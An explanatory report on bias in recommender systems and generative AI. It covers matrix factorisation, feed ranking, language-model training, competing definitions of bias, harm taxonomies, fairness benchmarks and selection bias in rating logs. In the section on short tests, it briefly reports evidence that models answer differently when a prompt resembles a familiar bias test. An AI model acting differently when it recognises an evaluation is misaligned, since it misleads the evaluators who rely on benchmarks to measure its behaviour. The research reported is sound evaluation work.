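# Bias in recommender systems and generative AI models: definitions, sources and remedies

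## How recommenders and generative models produce their output

A recommender system predicts what each user will respond to and selects or orders items accordingly, such as the next video, the products on a shop's front page or the posts in a social media feed. A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, produces new text or pictures in reply to a request. Both kinds of system learn from very large records of what people have done, written or drawn, and people now get much of what they read and watch through them. Recommended items make up the overwhelming majority of the content people consume on online platforms, according to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026). Critics call both kinds of system biased, a complaint that covers several different faults introduced at different stages of production.

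### The recommender pipeline

The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a recommender's lifecycle as a loop. The platform collects data from users, a model learns from the data, and the platform shows the model's recommendations to users, whose reactions become new data.

Recommender systems use explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is an opinion that users give deliberately, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. Most people rate only a tiny share of what a platform offers, so a table of ratings with one row per user and one column per item is almost empty. Platforms therefore rely on implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time, read as a sign of preference. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) also includes purchases, search patterns and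 mouse movements. Implicit feedback is plentiful but crude, because a platform can log that someone watched a clip for forty seconds but not whether they were glad they did.

The classic way to turn such a table into predictions is matrix factorisation, which rose to prominence with the Netflix Prize, a contest of the late 2000s to predict film ratings. The method gives every user and every item a vector, here just a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and combines the two:

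predicted response = user vector · item vector

The dot means multiplying the first number in one list by the first in the other, the second by the second, and so on, then adding the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, the first running from drama (negative) to comedy (positive) and the second from mainstream (negative) to quirky (positive). A user at (0.9, −0.5) likes mainstream comedy. For a mainstream comedy at (0.8, −0.4), the formula gives 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92, a strong match. For a quirky drama at (−0.7, 0.6), it gives −0.63 − 0.30 = −0.93, so the film ranks at the bottom of the list.

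Nobody assigns these numbers by hand. The system starts from arbitrary vectors, predicts a rating it already has, measures the error, nudges both vectors so that the error shrinks, and repeats this over all the known ratings many times. What it minimises is

sum over known ratings of (actual − predicted)² + λ × (squared length of user vector + squared length of item vector)

where λ sets a penalty on large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting the accidents of a few ratings. The sum runs over known ratings only, so whatever decides which ratings get into the log also shapes the vectors. And the axes take on whatever meaning best fits the data. When Koren and colleagues factorised the Netflix ratings, the main axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror for a male or adolescent audience to more serious films with strong female leads. The ratings alone had produced an axis that tracked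 the sex of the audience.

(The same paper uses "bias" for something harmless. Its fuller formula adds an offset for each item and each user: if the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* runs 0.5 above average and Joe rates 0.3 below it, the first guess for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9. Those offsets are the "biases", and they are ordinary corrections.)

Newer systems mostly still match users to items by comparing vectors, but they compute the vectors differently. In the now-standard two-tower design, one neural network turns a user's history and characteristics into a vector, and a second network does the same for items. A dot product typically still measures the match.

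No platform can run its best model on its whole catalogue for every visit. *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes catalogues of tens to hundreds of millions of items and time limits of tens of milliseconds per stage. For a decade, the industry has handled this constraint with a cascade. As *E2E-GRec* (2025) summarises it, a method that needs little computation retrieves a small set of candidates, more demanding models score and rank only those candidates, and a last step rearranges the list to serve aims such as diversity, fairness or revenue.

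The code that X (2026) published in May for the For You feed of its social network shows the whole sequence. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and adds posts from everywhere else whose vectors lie close to the user's. It removes duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then reads the user's past engagement and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen separate actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

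score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The system then lowers the scores of posts by repeated authors, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, and fills the feed with the highest-scoring posts. X's engineers write that they have removed every hand-engineered feature, so the transformer learns what is relevant from engagement histories. The weights, however, reflect a choice about what the feed is for.

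Some companies have begun to replace parts of the cascade with a model that generates recommendations directly. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the older approach, which scores every candidate and keeps the top few. Tencent's system can produce a whole list of items as one sequence, much as a chatbot produces a sentence.

### The generative pipeline

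Language models are trained on text, most of it from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of extracted text from before 2023, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Developers usually train on a much smaller selection. They remove duplicates and junk, and increasingly use another model to select pages that are good enough, which builds somebody's idea of good text into the training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses a scoring model to choose which pages to fetch.

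Most leading developers do not publish the details, but researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage of a model family. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that they drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, repeating some of the material they rated higher.

Training on this mix consists of one exercise. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model to reduce

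loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

A continuation that is common in the corpus becomes probable in the model, whether or not it is true or kind. Diffusion image generators are trained differently. Developers add random noise to a captioned picture and train the network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's request.

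After this training, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Further stages turn it into an assistant. *MALBO* (2025) outlines the standard process. People first write examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. People then compare answers, and their choices are used to train a reward model, whose scores are used to train the language model. One popular variant skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The Olmo 3 developers used this variant, followed by a round of reinforcement learning that relied partly on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some of their example answers were synthetic, so "human feedback" now describes the whole phase only loosely. The phase took only about 9 of 56 days for the 32-billion-parameter model.

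After training, the system prompt also shapes each answer. It is a set of standing instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the user's question, and the user may never see it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), ordinary computer code wrapped around the model, called the "harness", manages these instructions and assembles the model's input.

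The second is the sampling rule, which picks a token using the model's probabilities. Many systems first raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose that after "The nurse said that" the model gives "she" 60% and "he" 40%, ignoring all other words. At T = 1, the system picks "she" 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, the odds become 0.36 to 0.16, so it picks "she" about 69% of the time. As T approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. Lowering the temperature can therefore raise the share of female nurses in the generated stories from 60% to nearly 100% without any change to the model.

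### A working definition of bias

Whether 60% is too many depends on what it is compared with. Chen and colleagues complain that papers on recommenders define "bias" vaguely and inconsistently, and papers on generative models are no clearer or more consistent. This report defines bias broadly, as a systematic departure of a system's data or output from a stated standard. "Systematic" excludes occasional mistakes that don't lean in one direction. "Stated" matters more, because the same output can be biased by one standard and not by another.

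If a listener plays jazz and hip-hop equally but a music app fills four-fifths of the recommended list with hip-hop every week, the list is biased relative to the listener's own habits. Similarly, an image generator might draw a man in 90 of 100 pictures of "a doctor" in a country where 60% of doctors are men. That share is 30 percentage points above the share of men among doctors and 40 above an even split. If the developer reduces it to 60%, the output is no longer biased by the first standard but is still biased by the second. Measurement can't settle which standard is right, and the competing definitions of bias in the literature differ largely in their choice of standard and of the resulting harm.

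### Seven points of entry

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, begin with two hypothetical cases. A medical researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The dataset has too few women, so adding more records of women improves the model. A colleague tries the same with a model that underrates women's job applications, but it doesn't improve, because the labels are human ratings that already marked women down and more of them repeat the error. To distinguish such cases, Suresh and Guttag name seven sources of harm along the path from data to use, which they call biases mainly out of custom. Their examples come mostly from medicine, criminal justice and image recognition, but all seven sources have equivalents in feeds and chatbots.

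*Historical bias* arises even when the data record the world perfectly, because the world itself was unjust or lopsided. For example, a chatbot asked for a story about an engineer makes the hero a man because decades of text described an occupation full of men. Whether this counts as bias depends on the standard used, since the output does not depart from the historical record.

*Representation bias* means that the data under-represent some of the people who will use the system. A chatbot that learned mostly from English pages gives a Yoruba speaker clumsy answers. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, of which about 45% come from the United States and 1% from China.

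*Measurement bias* occurs when a system records a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. A video feed can't record enjoyment directly, so it records viewing time, and a clip that people watch in disgust counts as one they like. A proxy can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. When a family shares one television account, the log mixes a child's cartoons with a parent's thrillers, so the family gets more muddled recommendations than someone who lives alone.

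*Aggregation bias* arises when one model is used for groups that attach different meanings to the same thing. To "table" a proposal means to put it up for discussion in Britain but to shelve it in the United States, so a chatbot that always assumes one meaning will mislead users in one of the two countries. Suresh and Guttag give an example directly relevant to feeds, in which general-purpose language tools can mistake a Chicago teenager's quotation of a local rapper for aggression.

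*Learning bias* occurs when modelling choices widen gaps in how well a system works for different users. For example, when a company shrinks its chatbot to fit on a phone, the model has less capacity and can lose a minority dialect while keeping more common patterns. Similarly, if a feed's training objective adds up errors over all logged clicks, a user who clicks a thousand times a week counts a hundred times as much as one who clicks ten times.

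*Evaluation bias* occurs when a system is tested under conditions that differ from those in which it is used, as when a developer tests a chatbot on American exam questions and then releases it worldwide. The choice of metric can add to the problem by hiding poor performance for some users. For example, a system that is right 98% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 68% of the time for the rest has an overall accuracy of 95%.

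*Deployment bias* is a mismatch between the problem a system was built to solve and how people use it. For example, a recruiter might ask a chatbot designed for drafting letters to rank job applicants. A newspaper editor might treat a feed's trending list as a measure of what the public cares about, even though the platform tuned the list to hold attention.

Suresh and Guttag stress that the categories overlap and that a single product can show several. Their scheme describes one main round of data collection, which suits a credit-scoring model better than a chatbot. A chatbot's developers collect data at least three times, for the web corpus, the example answers and the comparisons. The same kind of bias can enter each time. For example, the corpus might include too few Swahili pages, and the people who compare the answers might include too few Swahili speakers.

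## What "bias" means and which harms each definition brings into view

If bias is a departure from a stated standard, its meaning depends on which standard is used. People who call a recommender or a chatbot biased usually compare its data or output with one of five standards: a true quantity, equal treatment or equal results for social groups, a fair depiction of those groups, even-handedness between political views, or what users say they want. The standard they choose largely determines which harm they measure.

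### Five standards

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it differs on average from the true quantity. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased in this sense. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as the most common understanding of bias in technical systems.

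Chen and colleagues apply the idea to recommenders. They define data bias as a mismatch between the distribution that produced the training data and the ideal distribution for testing the system. Ideally, a developer would check the model's predictions for every pairing of a user with an item and calculate the average error, or "risk":

true risk = (1 / number of all user-item pairs) × Σ over all pairs (expected error)

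But a platform has seen users respond to only a few items each, so it trains the model to minimise

empirical risk = (1 / number of observed pairs) × Σ over observed pairs (error)

If the platform picked the observed pairs at random, the two would be equal on average. In practice, users choose what to rate and the platform chooses what to show them. Suppose someone would give five stars to 10 films in a catalogue of 100 and two stars to the other 90, a true average of 2.3. If they rate nine of the films they love and nine of the rest, the average in the log is 3.5. Chen and colleagues point out that even a very large training set does not remove such a gap.

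This standard brings into view the harm of poor prediction, which gives users worse recommendations. It does not cover whether the true quantity is acceptable. A model that correctly predicts which job adverts men and women will click is statistically unbiased even if it keeps showing women the lower-paid jobs.

Even specialists in recommender systems use the terms for bias inconsistently. Chen and colleagues found that some researchers say "selection bias" where others say "observational bias", and that "selection bias" is used with different meanings in different papers. Their own list of seven biases includes unfairness to groups, which has to be judged by a different standard from prediction error. It also includes "inductive bias", the assumptions that engineers deliberately build into a model to help it generalise.

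Lawyers, regulators and researchers on algorithmic fairness compare groups. As Schwartz and colleagues explain, US courts generally recognise two kinds of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than people in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. Federal agencies' rule of thumb for hiring is that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a company hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.7, which the agencies would generally regard as evidence of adverse impact.

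Comparing groups reveals lost jobs, loans and homes, but averages can hide harm to individuals. Schwartz and colleagues note that an automated assessment can screen out a disabled person who could do the job, and closing the gap between group averages won't necessarily prevent this. Comparing outcomes also misses insults. A chatbot might help men and women equally well with their tax returns while telling both jokes about women drivers.

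Researchers who study generated text and pictures often define bias as unfair depiction and look for stereotypes, slurs and missing groups. This definition covers harm to people who never use the system, such as a nurse whose profession always appears as female. It does not cover unfair decisions about who gets a job or a loan. Researchers who use it must also decide whether a fair depiction reflects the real world or shows groups equally.

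AI companies have adopted a standard of political even-handedness. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the principle that ChatGPT shouldn't lean in any political direction. Under this standard, the harm is that a chatbot slants what people learn or loses the trust of those who notice a slant. There is no agreement on who or what should judge slant. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors relied on users' perceptions and, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Anthropic used AI models as graders. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that its two graders differed most over Llama 4, and that one grader sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of the answers sounded helpful but didn't engage with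 the request. Even-handedness also leaves out accuracy, because a model can treat a well-supported claim and a baseless one with equal courtesy.

The remaining standard is users' stated preferences, which critics of social media feeds invoke when they complain that a feed shows people what they click on rather than what they want. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar gap in its model of a recommender. The company can't observe how much a user actually benefits from a list of recommendations, so it estimates the benefit from the user's input, inferred preferences and any sparse feedback it receives. Asking users is one way to check the estimate, though they may say what they would like to want rather than what they do want. This standard brings into view the time and attention people spend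 on things they would rather not have seen. It leaves out harms to everyone except the user, including musicians who want an audience and neighbours mocked in posts the user is happy to see.

### One music app, several verdicts

Suppose women made 30% of the tracks in a music app's catalogue. Music by women accounts for 20% of users' past listening, and the app's recommender gives it 20% of the places in its lists. When the company asks users, they say they want 30%.

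| Standard | Share of music by women it calls for | Gap in the app's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Past listening | 20% | 0 points |
| Catalogue | 30% | −10 points |
| Users' stated wishes | 30% | −10 points |
| Equal exposure for women and men | 50% | −30 points |

An engineer and a singer can disagree about whether a recommender is biased and both be right, because the engineer built it to match listening habits and the singer compares its lists with the catalogue. Suppose the catalogue has 300 tracks by women and 700 by men, and the recommender fills 100 places with 20 tracks by women and 80 by men. The average track by a woman then gets about 58% as many places as the average track by a man, well below the 80% that the four-fifths rule would require if it covered playlists.

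The catalogue and the users' wishes both support a 30% share, but the two standards reflect different complaints. If users instead wanted 20%, the app would satisfy them and still under-represent the women in its catalogue. As things stand, raising the share to 30% would satisfy both standards but exceed past listening by 10 points. Raising it to 50% would exceed the catalogue share by 20 points, so no setting satisfies all four standards.

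Past listening is also an unreliable measure of what users want, because people could play only music they had come across. If earlier playlists rarely featured women, 20% understates how often users would choose them from a fairer selection. These percentages also don't measure how the app depicts women, since it could reach 30% while labelling all of them "soft vocals for studying".

### Sorting harms and sources

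In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach proposed a distinction between two kinds of harm that many later researchers have used. A system causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly among groups. It causes representational harm when it stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group. Crawford presented the distinction that year in a keynote at one of the main machine-learning conferences. According to Gizmodo, she told the audience that "bias" already had a specific mathematical meaning in their field, usually errors in estimation or sampling, and that they were neglecting their systems' unequal effects on different populations.

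Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and arrived at five categories. They kept representational and allocational harm and added three more:

- *Quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works worse for some groups, as when speech recognition keeps mishearing one accent. The speakers have to repeat themselves, feel that the product isn't meant for them, or lose the service altogether.
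- *Interpersonal harm* occurs when technology damages relations between people, for instance by making harassment easier.
- *Social system harm* affects society as a whole, for example by deepening inequality.

They also divide representational harm into subtypes. One is demeaning a group. In their example, searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up more adverts containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans. Another is erasure, as when a woman planning to marry her girlfriend searched for lesbian weddings and kept getting straight ones. The others are stereotyping, alienating a group, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and treating social categories as facts of nature. Allocational harm includes lost opportunities and money. For example, some video platforms withhold advertising revenue when software finds suspect words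 in a title. Many of those words also have innocent meanings, and the losses fall disproportionately on queer and trans creators and creators of colour.

Shelby and colleagues caution that the categories overlap and that one system can cause several harms at once. In the music app, women get fewer places in the lists, so they earn less in royalties (an economic loss) and listeners get the impression that women make little music (a representational harm). Fixing one harm doesn't necessarily fix the other, since the company could compensate women for the lost royalties but leave the lists, and the impression they give, unchanged.

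The NIST report sorts biases by origin instead. Systemic bias comes from the rules and practices of institutions, which can favour some groups without any conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from models that fit the data badly. Human bias comes from mental shortcuts, such as looking mainly for evidence that confirms existing beliefs. All three could contribute to the music app's 20%. Record labels may have promoted fewer women, the log may over-represent tracks that earlier playlists featured, and a product manager may have assumed that listeners want more of the same. Schwartz and colleagues argue that efforts to reduce bias concentrate on data and algorithms and overlook people and institutions. They add that no one can reduce the risk of bias to zero, and that some biases are deliberate and useful, such as when a shop favours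 products that match a customer's tastes.

Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm, from historical to deployment bias, cover much of the same ground in more detail. The word "bias" has so many meanings that some practitioners avoid it. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide to the Fairlearn software toolkit, defines unfairness by its effects on people. It avoids "bias" and "debiasing" when describing what the toolkit does, because social prejudice and insufficient data can produce the same harm and are often hard to tell apart.

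### The gap between motives and measurements

Researchers often cite one harm as the reason for their work but measure a different one. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues documented this in *Language (Technology) is Power*, a survey of natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle text. They searched the field's main archive for papers with the keywords "bias" or "fairness" released before May 2020, followed citations to and from those papers, and checked the leading conferences by hand. They excluded papers on speech and on unrelated senses of "bias", which left 146. They then classified each paper's stated motivation and its technique for measuring or reducing bias.

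| Concern | Papers that give it as a motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's typical language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

(The columns add up to more than 146 because some papers fall into several categories.)

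Thirty papers invoked the unfair distribution of things like jobs and credit, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. This mismatch was especially common in work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. These papers would show that the vector for a profession lies closer to "he" than to "she", then warn that a hiring tool using such vectors might discriminate, without testing one. Blodgett and colleagues object partly because the warning is unproven and partly because it implies that stereotyping matters only if it leads to something else. They want researchers to treat representational harms such as stereotyping as harmful in their own right.

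Another 23 papers gave a vague motivation or none, typically a sentence saying that systems shouldn't discriminate, without explaining what would count as discrimination. None of the 146 papers had a vague technique, because a formula has to measure something. The techniques in these 23 papers therefore relied on a standard that the papers didn't defend. About a third of the papers gave no moral reason and often treated bias simply as something that lowers accuracy.

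The phrase "racial bias" covered different findings. In some papers, it meant that names common among African Americans lay closer to unpleasant words in an embedding, a finding about how text depicts Black people. In others, it meant that abuse-detection software scored tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive, which can silence Black authors. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

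### Whether fairness means ignoring differences

The survey predates today's chatbots, but the aims of later tests are often just as vague. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, or standard tests, for generative language models. More than half measured associations, such as the jobs a model gives to men and to women, without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. Thirty-two of the 37 rewarded what Wang and colleagues call difference unawareness. A typical test swaps "man" for "woman" and penalises any change in the answer, so a model can get full marks by ignoring sex altogether.

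Ignoring group membership can produce plain errors. Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis, and Anthropic's Claude told a user that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. Wang and colleagues therefore built eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts or law. One question is whether a shop that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, a hijab or both. It may refuse only the cap, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four sets are normative, with answers that depend on values. They cover questions such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts.

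They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = correct answers to "different" questions / all "different" questions

contextual awareness = correct answers to "different" questions / (those correct answers + "alike" questions where the model singled out a group)

Both measures are needed. A model that names the right group in all 1,000 "different" questions but also singles out a group in all 1,000 "alike" questions scores a perfect 1.0 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

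In tests of ten models in late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on popular fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would reply that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also made them draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

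Equal treatment still has advantages. It is easy to test, and it spares a company from deciding which differences justify different treatment, a decision that has often gone badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that drawing distinctions in the wrong situation is discrimination and can make group differences look fixed and natural. They also note that recent US law has moved towards ignoring group membership. On the normative sets, a "correct" answer is one that agrees with the values the researchers say they wrote into the test, so a low score may reflect disagreement about affirmative action. Such disagreement can't excuse a low score on the descriptive sets, which test facts. For example, the US military draft has applied to men and not to women, and a model that answers otherwise is wrong whatever one thinks of the draft.

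Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, dispute that models lack this awareness. They suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment when they have to spot a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. In their two-step method, the model first classifies the situation as one that calls for equal or for different treatment, then answers the question using that classification. They tested the method on ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna, with the four normative datasets. It gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, even though one rival method gave the model two worked examples from the same dataset.

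Merely defining the two principles for the model helped less, which supports the view that the separate steps matter. But the experiment used only the value-laden questions, so it measures how readily a model can be led to adopt the test-makers' view. When the researchers corrected a model's classification in the first step, its final answers sometimes failed to improve or got worse.

### Whether short tests predict behaviour in use

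Even a test with a clear standard may measure something that never happens in practice. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, call many bias benchmarks "trick tests", contrived tasks designed to provoke a biased answer. In one well-known example, the model reads a sentence about a physician who hired a secretary because "he" was overwhelmed with clients, and has to work out who "he" is. The researchers then change the pronoun to "she" and see whether the model does worse, though few people use a chatbot for anything like this.

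Lum and colleagues compared such tests with three tasks closer to ordinary use. Seven models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to enter some occupation, character sketches of the kind that product designers use, and short reading exercises for learners of English. The researchers covered 40 occupations, had each model write at least 30 texts per task and occupation, and counted the pronouns. For each occupation, they took the share of texts about men and the share about women and calculated

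distance from parity = average over occupations of |share male − share female|

skew = average over occupations of (share male − share female)

They also measured how far the texts followed occupational stereotypes. These metrics can give different results for the same texts. If a model writes every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman, and there are as many male-typed occupations as female-typed ones, the skew is zero while the distance from parity is at its maximum of one.

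Of the three Llama 2 sizes, the middle one was the least biased on every short test, but in only two of the nine combinations of metric and realistic task. Picking a size at random would have done about as well. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a model that did well on bedtime stories didn't necessarily do well on reading exercises. Lum and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It covered seven models, which are now old, and a single type of bias, and they wrote the prompts themselves rather than taking them from real users.

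Newer models show a similar gap in a different setting. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which signal membership of the elite. The models first guessed people's social status from their surnames. They then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with identical qualifications under different names. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames a "high-status" probability 62 percentage points higher than common surnames, yet its scores for the applicants barely differed. Across the eight models, the strength of the association did not reliably predict the effect on decisions (r = 0.201, p = 0.633), but a correlation based on so few models is very imprecise. The applicants' files also contained plenty of relevant evidence, and stereotypes may affect scores more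 when there is less of it.

Short tests might mislead for at least two reasons. First, researchers often use pairs of sentences that are identical except for a word naming a group, which makes the signal unnaturally clear. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), detectors that separated such pairs perfectly, scoring 1.0, scored only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Second, models may recognise a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), prompts that resembled a familiar bias test drew fewer uses of "he" and more of "they" than prompts that looked less like a test. If this preliminary evidence holds up, the best-known benchmarks will be the least informative.

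The strongest evidence for short tests comes from Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*. They argue that earlier researchers found weak links between bias inside a model and bias on a task partly because those researchers measured the two differently. Sivakumar's team used the same metric for both, the difference in how often a model chooses an occupation when the sentence contains a male rather than a female pronoun. They applied it first to the model's raw word probabilities and then to its answers to multiple-choice prompts. For all four models they tested, the biases for individual occupations before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher. Correlations on a question-answering test ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

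This shows that prompting doesn't remove a model's stereotypes, but both measurements come from benchmark sentences rather than tasks involving a bedtime story or a job application. The correlation also shows only that a model that links nurses with women before prompting still does so afterwards. It doesn't show which of two models is more biased, which is closer to what Lum and colleagues asked. In Sivakumar and colleagues' figures, Falcon 40B was clearly less biased than Llama 3 8B before prompting (29% against 37%) but marginally more biased afterwards (28.2% against 27.8%). Llama 3 70B was the least biased of the four throughout, so the ranking partly carried over.

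Other studies are just as divided. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews some that found weak links when developers had trained a model further for a particular task, and others that found stronger links when developers had only prompted the model or had it write summaries.

Simple tests also have practical advantages. Wang and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions, which their benchmark uses, are easier to analyse and need less computing power than open-ended answers. They recommend using the scores to compare models rather than to measure absolute levels of bias, and they consider association tests useful for finding areas to examine more closely. Abdullah X's forced guesses served a similar purpose. Four of the eight models declined to infer status from any surname when allowed to, so a test that permitted refusals couldn't have compared them. Short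 tests are therefore a reasonable way to search for stereotypes across many groups and occupations, but a publisher choosing a model to write bedtime stories still needs to have each candidate write some and count the heroes in them.

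## Bias in records of user behaviour

Almost every log of clicks, viewing times and ratings is biased in the statistical sense. People choose what to rate, the platform chooses what to show them, items at the top of a page get more attention, and visible ratings influence later ones. A model trained on the log can easily fit these effects as if they were users' preferences.

### People choose what to rate

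Selection bias occurs because users decide which items to rate, so their ratings aren't a representative sample of the ratings they would give to everything. Most people watch films they expect to enjoy and never rate the ones they avoid. Statisticians call the missing ratings "missing not at random", because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been.

The best-known evidence comes from LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, which adjusted each listener's stream to their ratings. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) report a study they ran there in August and September 2006. They gave each participant thirty-second clips of ten songs picked at random from a pool of 1,000 and asked them to rate each song from one to five stars. They then compared these ratings with the ones the same people had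 already given to songs from the pool while using the service. The comparison covers 5,400 listeners with at least ten earlier ratings.

Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for the self-chosen ones. In the roughly 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song both times, the two ratings mostly agreed, so the participants hadn't simply become harsher during the study. Marlin and colleagues used data from 400 of the participants to estimate how likely each kind of opinion was to end up in the log.

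| Listener's opinion of a song | Estimated chance that the log contains the rating |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was about 16 times as likely to be in the log as a one-star opinion. About 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Asked how often they rated songs, 94% said "very often" for songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

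In a second account of the study, *Recommender Systems*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) use the service's design to explain why listeners seldom rated songs they felt neutral about. Rating was a listener's only way to influence the stream, so people had a reason to rate songs they wanted to hear again or never hear again. A shop or a film site gives people different reasons to rate, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to other services. The songs were a random sample, but the listeners weren't, because they had volunteered by clicking on a link.

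A log can under-represent one-star ratings even when they are common in it. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024) looked at 2,361 of the Yahoo listeners in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*. For songs the listeners chose themselves, one star was the most frequent rating, followed by five. For the random songs, however, each higher rating was rarer than the one below it, and there were very few high ratings.

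Selection bias damages both the model and the test meant to detect that damage. Marlin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary log that contains only five-star ratings. YouTube's came close in 2009, when about 90% of its ratings were the maximum. A model trained on the imaginary log learns to predict five stars for everything. The developer tests it on a held-out part of the log, which also contains only five-star ratings, and measures an error of zero. If users would give one star to everything they haven't rated, the model's error on those items is the largest possible.

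The effect was also large on real data. A standard model trained on LaunchCast ratings of songs that users chose themselves had an average error of 1.21 stars when predicting ratings of random songs. Making the model more complex helped it fit the training ratings but slightly increased its error on the random songs. When Marlin and colleagues built the probabilities in the table into the model, the average error fell to 0.71 stars.

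### Unseen items, top places and visible ratings

Unlike star ratings, clicks and viewing times rarely record dislike. Someone who has never played a song may dislike it or may never have come across it. Exposure bias arises when a developer treats both cases as dislike. Chen and colleagues list several things that determine what a user comes across, including the previous recommender, the user's searches, friends and location, and the item's popularity.

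A model trained on records of user behaviour can largely reproduce the choices of the recommender it replaces, because the records depend on what that recommender showed. Suppose an app shows song A to 10% of its users, and 40% of those who see it play it. The app shows song B to 80% of users, and 10% of those play it. In the log, 4% of users have played A and 8% have played B. A model that counts every missing play as a dislike will score B twice as high as A, although A appeals to four times as large a share of the people who see it (assuming the app picked those people at random). Some developers reduce the problem by giving missing clicks less weight than actual clicks, or by estimating separately whether the user saw the item.

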